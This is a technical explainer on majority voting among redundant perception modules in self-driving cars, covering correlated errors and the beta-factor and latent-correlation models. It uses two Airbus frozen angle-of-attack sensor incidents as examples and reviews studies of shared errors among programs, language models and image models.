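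They also point out that correlation does not require any contact between the voters. It is enough that some cases are harder than others. For equally good voters who err independently on any given case,

r = variance of p across cases / (p̄ × (1 − p̄))

where p is the probability of a correct answer on a given case and p̄ is its average.

Suppose three modules are each right 95% of the time in clear weather and 55% of the time in fog, and a fifth of driving is in fog. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each kind of weather. Across all driving, each module is right 87% of the time, and the correlation between any two modules' errors, r, is 0.23. The majority is wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with 4.6% for three independent modules that are always 87% accurate. About 94% of the vote's errors happen in fog.

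If fog instead lowers each module's accuracy to 45%, adding modules eventually does harm. One module is wrong in 15% of all cases, and a majority of three is wrong in 12%. With very many modules, the majority is almost always right in clear weather and almost always wrong in fog, so it is wrong in 20% of cases. A test that mixes both kinds of weather would show that each module is 85% accurate, which would make voting seem reliable.

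### Rare failures and the beta-factor model

The effective number of votes describes the variance of an average, so it can make rare failures seem less likely than they are. Reliability engineers analyze these failures with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming proposed for nuclear plants in 1975. It assumes that a share β of each module's failures comes from a cause that makes all the modules fail at once, and that the rest are independent.

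If each module fails with a small probability q, a two-of-three vote fails with a probability of about

βq + 3((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers cases where two modules fail independently. Suppose each module fails once in 1,000 cases. Without shared failures, the vote fails about 3 times in a million. If a tenth of the failures are shared, it fails 102 times in a million, 34 times as often.

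For rare failures, β is almost the same as the correlation r. Shared failures cause 98% of the vote's failures, even though the formula for the effective number of votes gives 2.5 for these three modules, a value that suggests they have lost little independence.

Adding or improving modules barely helps unless it also reduces shared failures. Halving each module's independent failures lowers the vote's failure rate by less than 2%. β would have to be about 0.3% or lower for shared failures to cause no more than half of the vote's failures. Testing whether β is that low is hard, because even with β at 10%, a shared failure occurs only once in 10,000 cases.

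Shared causes matter less, in relative terms, when the modules are unreliable. If each module fails in 10% of cases and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, the vote fails in 3.3% of cases, compared with 2.8% if all failures were independent. In bad weather, the failure rate of a single AI perception module is probably closer to 10% than to one in 1,000.

### An error rate that more modules cannot reduce

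The beta-factor model treats a shared cause as either present or absent. In practice, a scene can be slightly or very hard, and this affects all the modules to some extent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, describe this with a one-factor Gaussian model. Each module has a score

Z = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε

W is the difficulty of the case, which is the same for all modules, and ε is the module's own bad luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), so Z does too. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the score is shared. A module is right if its score is at most Φ⁻¹(p), which happens with probability p. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ.

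For a case of known difficulty W, only the ε terms still vary, so the modules err independently. Each is then right with probability

Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × W) / √(1 − ρ))

In a very large group, the share of modules that are right is almost exactly equal to this probability. The majority is therefore wrong whenever it is below one half, which happens when W is greater than Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ. The probability of such a hard case is

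Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

and this is the error rate that a majority vote approaches as the group grows. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.58, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.84 and √ρ is 0.76, so the result is Φ(−1.105), or 13.5%. The value of 0.58 is close to the averages that Li and Hai estimated for pairs of language models from different families.

| Number of modules, each 80% accurate | Majority error if independent | Majority error if ρ = 0.58 |
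|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 16.8% |
| Very many | 0% | 13.5% |

Three modules achieve about half of the possible improvement, and all the others together achieve the rest. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that, in this model, even the best possible way of combining the votes has the same error limit. To get below it, the machine needs modules with less shared difficulty, or more information from each module than a yes or a no.

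The correlation ρ in this model is a latent correlation, which means that it applies to the hidden scores. The correlation r between the errors themselves is lower. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.58, two given modules are both wrong in 9.7% of cases, compared with 4% under independence. This gives

r = (0.097 − 0.2²) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.35

Confusing the two correlations leads to large mistakes. An engineer who measures r = 0.35 and puts it into the formula for large groups gets a limiting error rate of about 8% instead of 13.5%. Conversely, putting 0.58 into the formula for the effective number of votes gives a ceiling of 1.7 instead of 2.8. Even the correct ceiling has to be used carefully, because three independent modules would be wrong in 10.4% of cases, compared with 13.5% for an unlimited number of these correlated modules.

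Error correlation also has a lower maximum when modules differ in accuracy. In the example car, r between the fusion and camera modules could not exceed 0.55, even if every fusion error were also a camera error. An r of 0.5 would therefore mean that nearly all fusion errors are also camera errors.

### When agreement is weak evidence

In the example with three modules and ρ = 0.58, a unanimous vote is wrong 8.8% of the time, compared with 1.5% if the errors were independent. O'Leary cites Einhorn's 1974 argument that consensus is necessary for correctness but does not guarantee it. How often a consensus is wrong depends on the correlation.

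Li and Hai show that a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a split vote when errors are more strongly correlated in one state of the world than in the other. Suppose three modules each detect 70% of real hazards and each raise a false alarm 5% of the time on a clear road, independently of one another. But in 2% of clear moments, something harmless, such as steam from a drain, makes all three report an obstacle.

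| Modules that report a hazard | Probability if there is a hazard | Probability if the road is clear | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 34.3% | 2.0% | 17 |
| Exactly two | 44.1% | 0.7% | 63 |
| Exactly one | 18.9% | 13.3% | 1.4 |

Alarms from two of the three modules are almost four times as strong evidence of a real hazard as alarms from all three. When the hazard is real, one of the modules usually misses it, so three alarms suggest steam. A weighted vote with positive weights can't express this, because each additional alarm raises the total. For three modules, designers could instead specify the right response to each of the eight vote patterns, but they would need to be very sure of their numbers before letting a car brake for two alarms and not for three.

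A more practical use of the correlations is to adjust the threshold. Li and Hai tested this with 174,384 votes by 28 language models to accept or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They estimated accuracies and correlations on half of the items and measured the results on the other half, using several ratios between the penalties for wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an item.

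On their scale, a majority vote had an average cost of 60.25. Choosing the threshold based on costs, but assuming the models were independent, reduced this to 52.50. Also accounting for correlations reduced it to 50.77 and changed the threshold in 41% of cases. About four-fifths of the total reduction therefore came from considering costs. The benefit could be quite different for a car, because its modules use partly different data, whereas these models all read the same text.

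Correlation also affects which modules are worth having. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors are independent, the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate models. If errors are correlated, a less accurate module that fails on different cases can be the better choice.

Bugaud tried to correct the weights for shared errors. Five of the 17 models came from one family, and with log-odds weights, a mistake they shared could decide the vote. On 2.5% of the questions in one benchmark, the best single model was right but the majority was wrong. The weighted vote got none of these questions right, partly because of how Bugaud selected them. Giving each family a single vote, weighted by the family's accuracy, raised the score on these questions to 26%. But accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on a much larger group of easier questions, probably because weak families now had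 more influence. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out.

A milder correction worked better. Bugaud divided each model's weight by the size of its family raised to the power 0.4, and multiplied it by the accuracy of the family's best member. Five equally weighted models from the same family then count as about 2.6 models before the accuracy adjustment. The correction improved accuracy on all three benchmarks, but only by 0.17 to 0.31 percentage points.

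### Two frozen sensors and one that worked

Ice has twice caused two of an Airbus's three angle-of-attack sensors to agree on a wrong value while the third was right. These sensors are small vanes that turn with the airflow.

XL Airways Germany Flight 888T, on 27 November 2008, was a check flight of an Airbus A320 that the airline was about to return to its owner, Air New Zealand. David and Sartorius (2011), investigators at the BEA, the French air accident authority, describe the accident in *Hands across the sea*. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering the sensors, and water had got inside. According to the BEA's *Information Sheet I*, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet. James Albright, who reproduces the BEA's findings on an aviation website, gives their readings as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees.

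The two sensors sit on opposite sides of the fuselage, which helps when the aircraft flies slightly sideways but did not protect against water that reached both. The monitoring system gave the crew no warning because the sensors had frozen at almost the same time and at nearly the same angle.

One clue came from a different source. One computer calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The results differed, and a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew did not notice it.

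Later the crew decided to demonstrate the stall protection at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus's programme specified 14,000 feet. They slowed down and waited for the protection to activate, but it never did because the computers were using the frozen sensors, which still showed a normal cruising angle. Sensor 3 was working, and it triggered the stall warning at 99 knots. By then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up. The captain added thrust, the nose rose to more than 50 degrees and the aircraft fell into the sea 62 seconds after the first warning. All seven people on board died. The improvised low-altitude test and the position of the stabiliser were also causes of the crash.

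The computers did reject data on this flight, but apparently because of airspeed rather than angle of attack. Ten seconds after the stall warning, the controls switched to a mode without automatic trim. *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes* (CONF iture, vilas and colleagues, 2015), a discussion among pilots, quotes an unattributed explanation, probably from the BEA's full report. According to this explanation, the airspeeds from air data units 1 and 2 diverged as the aircraft rolled, and the computers then rejected all three units. David and Sartorius do not mention any earlier rejection of sensor 3.

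The rejection is better documented for Lufthansa Flight 1829, an Airbus A321 that took off from Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. According to the manufacturer's analysis in the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, the German air accident investigators, the computers compared the angles from all three sensors and rejected any air data unit whose value was too far from the mean. As long as units 1 and 2 were both accepted, the computers used only those two for their calculations and kept sensor 3 as a check and a reserve.

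About eight minutes after take-off, sensors 1 and 2 froze and gave a constant angle of about 4.5 degrees. This was harmless at first, but the angle at which the stall protection acts gets smaller as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. As the aircraft accelerated, this threshold fell to 4.2 degrees. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot at 08:03:52, the protection immediately pushed the nose down. Normally this would reduce the measured angle and end the manoeuvre, but a frozen sensor can't measure the change.

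The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. The captain pulled the sidestick all the way back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, after losing roughly 4,000 feet. The pilots had to keep pulling back for most of the next hour to stay level.

The computers rejected unit 3, the only one with a correct angle, at 08:04:54. The protection had started to push the nose down 62 seconds earlier, so the rejection did not cause the dive. The computers had been ignoring sensor 3's value all along. Technicians on the ground, who had received the readings of all three sensors, first suggested switching off unit 3, which changed nothing. At 08:52 they told the crew that the two matching sensors might be the frozen ones. The crew then switched off unit 2. Because the computers had already rejected unit 3, this left them with only one accepted unit, and they turned off the stall protection. The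 rejection had therefore made the fault easier to stop. The aircraft then flew normally.

The same fault made the stall protection miss a real danger on Flight 888T and react to a nonexistent one on Flight 1829. A median of the three sensors would not have prevented either error, because two of the three values were wrong. More sensors of the same kind would not necessarily have helped. An official directive copied in the forum thread *How safe is (airbus) fly by wire?* describes an Airbus A330 on which all the angle-of-attack sensors jammed during one climb, possibly because of plates fitted to each.

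After the Lufthansa incident, the European authorities made an emergency procedure mandatory, in which pilots switch off two of the three air data units to disable the protection. A later directive, EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015), covers sensor replacement. A U.S. Department of Transportation rule for the A320 family requires software that better detects blocked sensors, including several at once. One way to do this without a vote is to compare each sensor with its own past readings. On the Lufthansa flight, the frozen value did not change for an hour and a half, even during a turn and a dive, when a working vane's reading would have changed. Shared errors in AI modules are harder to recognise this way, because a camera network in fog can produce new, plausible output for every frame while missing the same obstacle as the lidar.

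## How often do AI modules make the same mistake?

The earlier calculations assumed, without data, that the fusion module repeated a quarter of the camera module's errors. Researchers have measured shared errors in programs, language models and image models. Almost all of these systems worked from identical input, whereas a car's modules share only some of theirs. The figures therefore show what can happen, but designers can't use them to predict how often a camera and a radar will make the same mistake.

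### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the first large test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, without working together, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

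The programs rarely failed. Six never did, and the average program failed about 700 times in a million. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

The published counts can be used to calculate how well voting would have worked. Averaged over all 2,925 possible trios, at least two of the three versions fail on 37 inputs in a million. Voting therefore cuts the failure rate by a factor of 19, but if the versions failed independently, the vote would fail on only about one input in a million. In the beta-factor model, the rate of 37 in a million corresponds to a shared portion of about 5%.

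Algirdas Avizienis, a co-inventor of N-version programming, and his colleagues blamed the result on how Knight and Leveson had run the experiment, and argued that a stricter development process would have kept the versions more separate. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that using several versions is useless. The numbers are compatible with both positions. A factor of 19 may well justify writing three programs, but a failure rate calculated by assuming independence would have been wrong by a factor of more than 30.

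Shared misreadings of the specification are an obvious explanation, but not the only one. When Knight, Leveson and Susan Brilliant traced the failures to faults in the code, they found versions that failed on the same inputs because of logically unrelated mistakes. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 how this can happen. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. For two versions written separately,

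P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If two modules failed independently, the probability that both fail would equal the first term alone. The second term reflects how much inputs vary in difficulty (see the previous section), and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In Knight and Leveson's data, two randomly chosen versions both failed on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with about 0.5 in a million if all inputs had been equally hard.

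### Shared errors in trained models

Trained models share far more of their errors than those 27 programs did. In the experiment from the previous section, Li and Hai had their 28 language models approve or reject 1,557 items:

- 400 factual claims, each with a piece of evidence that supported or refuted it
- 400 solutions to maths problems, half of them with a planted arithmetic error
- 357 short programs, 157 of them with a deliberate bug
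- 400 answers to trick questions, either true or a common misconception

Each model voted on each item four times, once with randomness switched off and three times with it on.

The median latent correlation between repeated votes by the same model was 1.00. Taking the majority of three votes from one model lowered the average loss by only 0.001, so a machine that runs the same network three times on the same frame probably gains almost nothing. Between models from different families, the average correlation was 0.58 for items that deserved approval and 0.60 for items that didn't, with most pairs between 0.24 and 0.85. If each model is 80% accurate, a majority vote among an unlimited number of them would remove 79% of a single model's error at a correlation of 0.24, but only 10% at 0.85.

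These averages come from models small enough to run on one graphics processor. Among eight stronger models accessed through online services, the correlation was 0.78 for trick questions and 0.90 for factual claims, but the researchers could estimate it for only ten pairs of models on the trick questions and three pairs on the factual claims. They had to exclude any model that approved or rejected nearly everything, because its votes varied too little to estimate a correlation.

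Newer models still tend to fail on the same problems. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compared nine models on 193 puzzles written by people. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 come from different companies, yet Opus 5.5 failed 73% of the puzzles that GPT-6.1 failed, compared with 28% of all the puzzles. Based on these figures, both models failed about 17% of the puzzles, compared with 6% if their failures had been independent.

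Bugaud tested 17 models on questions about images, and these measurements are the closest to machine perception. The correlation between two models' scores on the main test of 20,001 questions averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. From the correlations, Bugaud calculated that the 17 models are equivalent to 2.9 independent voters on that test, and to 2.5 and 3.6 on two others. The formula for the effective number of votes gives fewer than two on the main test. The best models from each of the eight families scored 86.63% together, compared with 86.70% for all 17. All the models received the same images, so these results are evidence about several networks that share one camera.

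For programs written by AI, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, repeated Knight and Leveson's question on a much larger scale. Twelve language models solved 224 programming problems in five programming languages and with three styles of instruction. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests, as a team using N-version programming would. For each pair of remaining programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number to expect from chance,

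F₁ × F₂ / T

where F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of tests that each program failed and T is the total. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce. For tests of extreme inputs, such as the largest size allowed, it was 72%. Safety-critical machines have redundancy largely for the sake of unusual situations, so it is worrying that the errors overlapped more there.

The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They relied on totals such as the size of a grid and ignored how its values were arranged. Counting shared test failures can therefore understate how often programs share a flaw. Two modules that fail on different frames in a test may still have the same weakness.

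### What this costs a vote

Shared errors reduce the benefit of voting but rarely remove it. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, a vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and a vote among five achieved 44%. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Votes among programs from the strongest pair of models reached 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that the better model scored alone.

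Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, similarly found that a vote was less accurate than its best member. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model was right on 90.5% of them, and a majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure is inflated if it includes questions that only one model got wrong, because those would count as full agreement.

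The researchers conclude that shared errors make majority voting useless here, but I think that is only part of the explanation. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, much better than the fifteen models' average of 74.6%. With independent errors it would have reached about 98%, so shared errors account for the shortfall. But the comparison with the best model also reflects giving every model one vote, when the weakest was right only 57.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues compared the best model only with a plain majority, so their result doesn't rule out that weighting the votes would have helped.

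*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) separates the two effects better. Across all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote on hard questions was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. Chen then compared votes among six models of similar accuracy with repeated votes by the single best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 among the six models and 0.80 among the repeated votes. With three votes on each side, the mixed group was on average 2.7 points more accurate, and it was more accurate in all 60 ways of dividing the data. On a set of maths problems where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage shrank to 2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

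Li and Hai measured the effect of shared errors using a loss that accounts for how serious each error is. The loss is the share of good items that a group rejects plus the share of bad items it accepts, with the second share multiplied by a factor between ¼ and 4. Choosing the threshold according to the seriousness of each error accounted for about four-fifths of the improvement over a majority vote. Also accounting for correlations lowered the average loss (times 100) by a further 1.73. This reduction was probably not due to chance, since the 95% interval is 0.68 to 2.33.

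The full method's benefit depended on the kind of group, which the averages don't show. It lowered the loss by 20% for groups with different models, but by only 2% for groups made up of one model's repeated votes. A better threshold therefore helps little unless the votes differ from one another.

Measured correlations were more useful for predicting how well a group would do. Li and Hai's predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in actual losses on held-out items when they used the correlations, compared with 84% when they assumed independence. An engineer who has to state a failure rate before a machine goes on sale may therefore benefit more from measuring correlations than the small change in the threshold suggests. However, in 77% of cases the estimated correlations were inconsistent with one another, and the researchers had to adjust them before using them.

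Adding more voters had modest and uneven effects. Going from 3 models to 25 lowered the loss from 0.245 to 0.194 for factual claims and from 0.527 to 0.458 for programs, but raised it from 0.895 to 0.921 for maths solutions. Many of the small models were little better than chance at spotting a planted error, so adding more models mostly added noise.

### When every model is wrong

A rule that picks one of the modules' answers will be wrong whenever all of those answers are wrong. Chen measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers, and found that every model was wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%, and a more detailed one predicted 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems (the 95% interval is 3.0% to 8.1%), but all the models seem to get the same problem wrong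 more often than the correlations between pairs suggest.

The gap grew steadily with the number of models. The prediction was right by construction for two models and off by a factor of 2.5 for all 67. A car with three modules is near the low end of this range, where the gap is small. Still, Chen points out that even for three models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all three fail.

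This matters for a two-of-three vote, and in an unexpected direction. Such a vote fails with probability

P(1 and 2 wrong) + P(1 and 3 wrong) + P(2 and 3 wrong) − 2 × P(all wrong)

Suppose three modules decide by majority vote, and each pair is wrong together in 2% of cases. If all the pairs fail on the same cases, the vote is wrong 2% of the time. If each pair fails on different cases, the vote is wrong 6% of the time. A majority vote therefore does better when the shared errors fall on the same cases. A rule that brakes whenever any module reports a hazard does worse in that situation, because it misses a hazard only when all three modules do. Engineers who record only pairwise correlations can't tell which situation they have.

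The form of the question also affects the result. When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions with answer options, at least one model got each question right. Without the options, there were 10 questions that no model got right. With four options and dozens of models, at least one will usually guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests can hide questions that none of the models can really answer. A vote on whether to brake has only two options, so a lucky guess is even more likely. But modules that are wrong about braking must all give the same wrong answer, so the 87% in the Colombian study would be 100%.

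Some shared errors come from the test rather than the models. Manrique and colleagues looked at the ten questions that the fewest models answered correctly. Two required a document that the models had not received, one depended on a court ruling from after their training, and one had a contradictory answer option ("thirty percent (10%)"). An error in the answer key for Chen's maths problems would likewise make all 67 models appear to have failed.

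The same thing can happen with recordings from a car, which people usually label to establish what was on the road. If they overlook a pedestrian, modules that missed the pedestrian are counted as correct, and a module that detected the pedestrian is counted as giving a false alarm. Bad labels can therefore hide shared errors, as well as make correct modules appear to share one. Labellers are most likely to overlook a person when the image is poor, which is also when the camera module is most likely to miss one.

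### Does it help to use different families?

Designers who want independent errors usually buy models from different makers, but the evidence that this works is weaker than the practice suggests. The table lists average correlations between the errors of pairs of models.

| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Bugaud, three sets of questions about images | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.46 to 0.58 |
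| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Li and Hai, items that deserve rejection | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The figures can be compared only within each study, because Li and Hai report latent correlations, which are higher than correlations between the errors themselves. In their data, models from the same family were less alike than models from different families, but the two sets of pairs also differed in size and ability. After adjusting for ability and type of task, Li and Hai found no detectable difference between the sets. Manrique and colleagues found that models grouped by ability rather than by maker. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the same company makes both Claude models.

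Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why even a real drop in correlation may achieve little. They had pairs of models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. With error rates p₁ and p₂ on false claims and a correlation r between the errors, this happens with probability

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

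The researchers tested 15 models on five datasets. They used the models' written answers and also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a judgement from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, choosing the second model from a different family lowered the correlation between the two models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The probes made fewer shared errors than the written answers (9.1% compared with 13.3%), but only because they were more accurate, as their errors were at least as correlated.

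The formula also shows that, for unreliable modules, a small reduction in error rate can prevent as many shared mistakes as a noticeable reduction in correlation. If two modules are each wrong 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.36, they are wrong together in 9.8% of cases. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Lowering each module's error rate to about 17.5%, with the correlation unchanged, has the same effect.

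If each module is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the first term of the formula is one in a million, and almost all shared errors come from the second. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 removes 28% of shared errors. To get the same reduction through accuracy alone, designers would have to cut each module's error rate by about 28%. So the finding that families hardly matter holds for models that are often wrong, and designers should not apply it to modules that rarely are.

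Other ways of making modules differ have had mixed results:

- Nogueira and colleagues found that votes among programs from a single model achieved about a quarter of the possible gain, compared with 44% for programs from different models. Mixing programming languages helped less (from 37% to 44%), and changing the instructions made almost no difference.
- When Li and Hai let models reason step by step before voting, the correlation fell among eleven smaller models, by 0.19 for factual claims and 0.11 for trick questions on the pairs they could compare directly. They found no clear change among the eight strong models.

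None of these studies varies only the training data. Models from different makers also differ in architecture and training method, and they often learn from much of the same text, so it is unclear how much separate training data would reduce shared mistakes.

### Predicting and detecting shared errors

To measure correlations between modules' errors directly, engineers need test cases with known answers, and many of them if errors are rare. Two recent methods are designed to need fewer.

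Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, predict shared errors from text unrelated to the test. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the replies with a program similar to those that make zip files. Two replies with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. Tieman and Markou then corrected for the replies' length and the characters they used. Pairs of models whose replies had less in common also chose the same wrong answer less often on ten separate tests, though the correlation was modest, at about −0.2. Differences in meaning between the replies did not predict fewer shared errors after accounting for structure.

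Groups of five models selected for their differences using this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under a majority vote, compared with 12.7 for other groups of equal ability. Correct answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4. The rest of the reduction in wrong answers came from more votes ending without a majority, and a car would need a prepared response for such cases. The method compares text, so it doesn't apply directly to a radar detector and a map.

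Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They show each model two statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both statements, they must both have accepted the false one. The models therefore share errors at least as often as this happens.

The minimum can be far too low because the check misses errors where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. It caught between 5% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the models and the method of reading their judgements. It caught the fewest with methods trained to answer such pairs consistently, because they rarely contradict themselves.

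A similar check might work for perception. An obstacle doesn't disappear when a picture is reversed left to right. If two modules both report an obstacle in a frame and both report none in its mirror image, they are both wrong about one of the two pictures, and an engineer can tell this without knowing which one. But the check would miss the error that matters most, such as a fallen ladder that neither module recognises in either picture.

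The researchers also trained a detector to flag shared errors among the claims that two models accept. Given a shared error and a correct agreement from the kind of data it was trained on, it ranked the shared error as more suspicious 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On other datasets this fell to 64–66%. In a car, unfamiliar scenes are a likely cause of shared errors, and such a detector would be weakest on them.

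### Cameras, radar and lidar

Very few published studies measure how often camera, radar and lidar modules miss the same object in bad weather. Researchers usually report each sensor separately, as Wei and colleagues do in their ratings for rain and fog. *K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022) reports on recordings from all three sensors in fog, rain and snow, and found that a radar detector performed better than a lidar detector in sleet and heavy snow. Such results show which sensor works better in each kind of weather, but not whether the two miss the same objects.

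Engineers can learn very little about how often modules make the same mistake from each module's separate error rate. Suppose that in fog a camera module misses 40% of pedestrians and a lidar module misses 30%. Both could miss the same pedestrian in 0% to 30% of cases, and the figure would be 12% if their errors were independent. To find the true figure, engineers have to record which modules detected each pedestrian. Any manufacturer with a test fleet could compile this data from its recordings, but has little reason to publish it.

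There is a theoretical reason to hope that different sensors do better than different language models. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions made by two different methods, A and B:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two fail together less often than independent versions would. Suppose half of all hazards occur at night, and a camera misses 20% of hazards at night and 2% by day, or 11% overall. The table shows how often the camera and the radar both miss a hazard, for two invented radars that also miss 11% overall. Within the day and within the night, the two sensors' errors are independent.

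| | Radar misses at night | Radar misses by day | Both sensors miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard at the same times as for the camera | 20% | 2% | 2.0% |
| Hard at the opposite times | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |

If difficulty had nothing to do with the time of day, the two would miss 1.2% of hazards together. Real radars don't get worse by day, but they have trouble with some things that cameras see well, such as an object that reflects radio waves poorly. Other conditions are hard for all the sensors. A child behind a parked van is hidden from both the camera and the lidar, and radar may not detect the child reliably either. Heavy rain makes every sensor somewhat worse. Whether the differences between sensors outweigh these shared difficulties has to be measured.

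The correlations for language models therefore can't stand in for the missing figures, and they could be either too high or too low. Language models all work from the same text, so their errors are likely to be more alike than errors from different sensors. But a fusion module that adopts the camera module's conclusion could share more errors with it than two language models share with each other.

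The error rates also differ. Many of the models in these studies were wrong on 10% to 40% of cases, partly because researchers choose questions hard enough to reveal differences between models. In Li and Hai's model, a latent correlation of 0.58 means that if two modules are each wrong 20% of the time, the second shares about half of the first one's errors. If each is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the same correlation means the second shares about 8.5% of the first one's errors. No measurement confirms that the correlation stays the same as errors become rarer. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, where failures were about that rare, a second program shared about 2% of the first one's failures. Chen's results on maths problems suggest that models like Li and Hai's can underestimate how often large groups fail together.

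Finally, the questions in these tests are separate, so a shared error on one does not affect the next. But a car's cameras record the same obstacle in dozens of successive frames. If glare hides the obstacle from two modules in one frame, it will probably hide it in the next frame too, so even voting thirty times a second is unlikely to correct the error.

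## What happens when the weights are wrong?

Fixed weights reflect how accurate the modules were when the designers measured them. Suppose the example car drives into fog and its fusion module's accuracy falls from 95% to 70%. The camera and map modules stay at 85% and 75%, the errors are still independent, and the weights are still 2.94, 1.73 and 1.10.

The fusion module outweighs the other two by 2.94 to 2.83, so the car follows it every time and is right 70% of the time. A plain two-of-three majority would do much better:

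| Modules that are right | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.75 | 44.6% |
| Fusion and camera | 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.25 | 14.9% |
| Fusion and map | 0.70 × 0.15 × 0.75 | 7.9% |
| Camera and map | 0.30 × 0.85 × 0.75 | 19.1% |
| Majority is right | | 86.5% |

The old weights therefore more than double the error rate, from 13.5% to 30%.

The fusion module can lose more accuracy than the camera module if it relies mainly on lidar. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) found that a network combining camera and lidar still performed well when the camera was blocked but lost much of its performance when the lidar was blocked. If the camera module's accuracy also falls, to 60%, the majority is right in 76.5% of cases, which is still better than 70%.

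As calculated earlier, majority voting is better than the old weights once the fusion module's accuracy falls below 94.4%, a drop of only 0.6 percentage points. The accuracy lost by keeping the old weights is tiny at first, but it reaches 3 percentage points if the module's accuracy is 90% and 16.5 points if it is 70%.

In clear weather, the old weights are only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. If more than 2.2% of driving is in fog, the majority vote is more accurate overall. If fog is rarer than that, the fusion module's average accuracy is still above 94.4%, and the log-odds formula still produces weights that follow it everywhere. Those weights are correct on average across all driving but badly wrong in fog.

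### Weights from a small test

Designers usually estimate accuracy from a test set. If a module was right in k of m cases, its log-odds weight is ln(k / (m − k)). Berend and Kontorovich note that this weight is infinite for a module that made no errors in the test. A fusion module that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 test cases without an error, and its infinite weight would then decide every vote. If two modules with infinite weights disagree, the sum is undefined, which Berend and Kontorovich count as an error.

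They study two more cautious formulas. One uses the weight k/m − ½, which can never exceed ½. The other is Bayesian:

w = ln((α + k) / (β + m − k))

Here α and β describe what the designers believed before the test, as if they had already seen the module be right α times and wrong β times. The table uses α = β = 1.

| Test result | Log-odds weight | k/m − ½ | Bayesian weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 right | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
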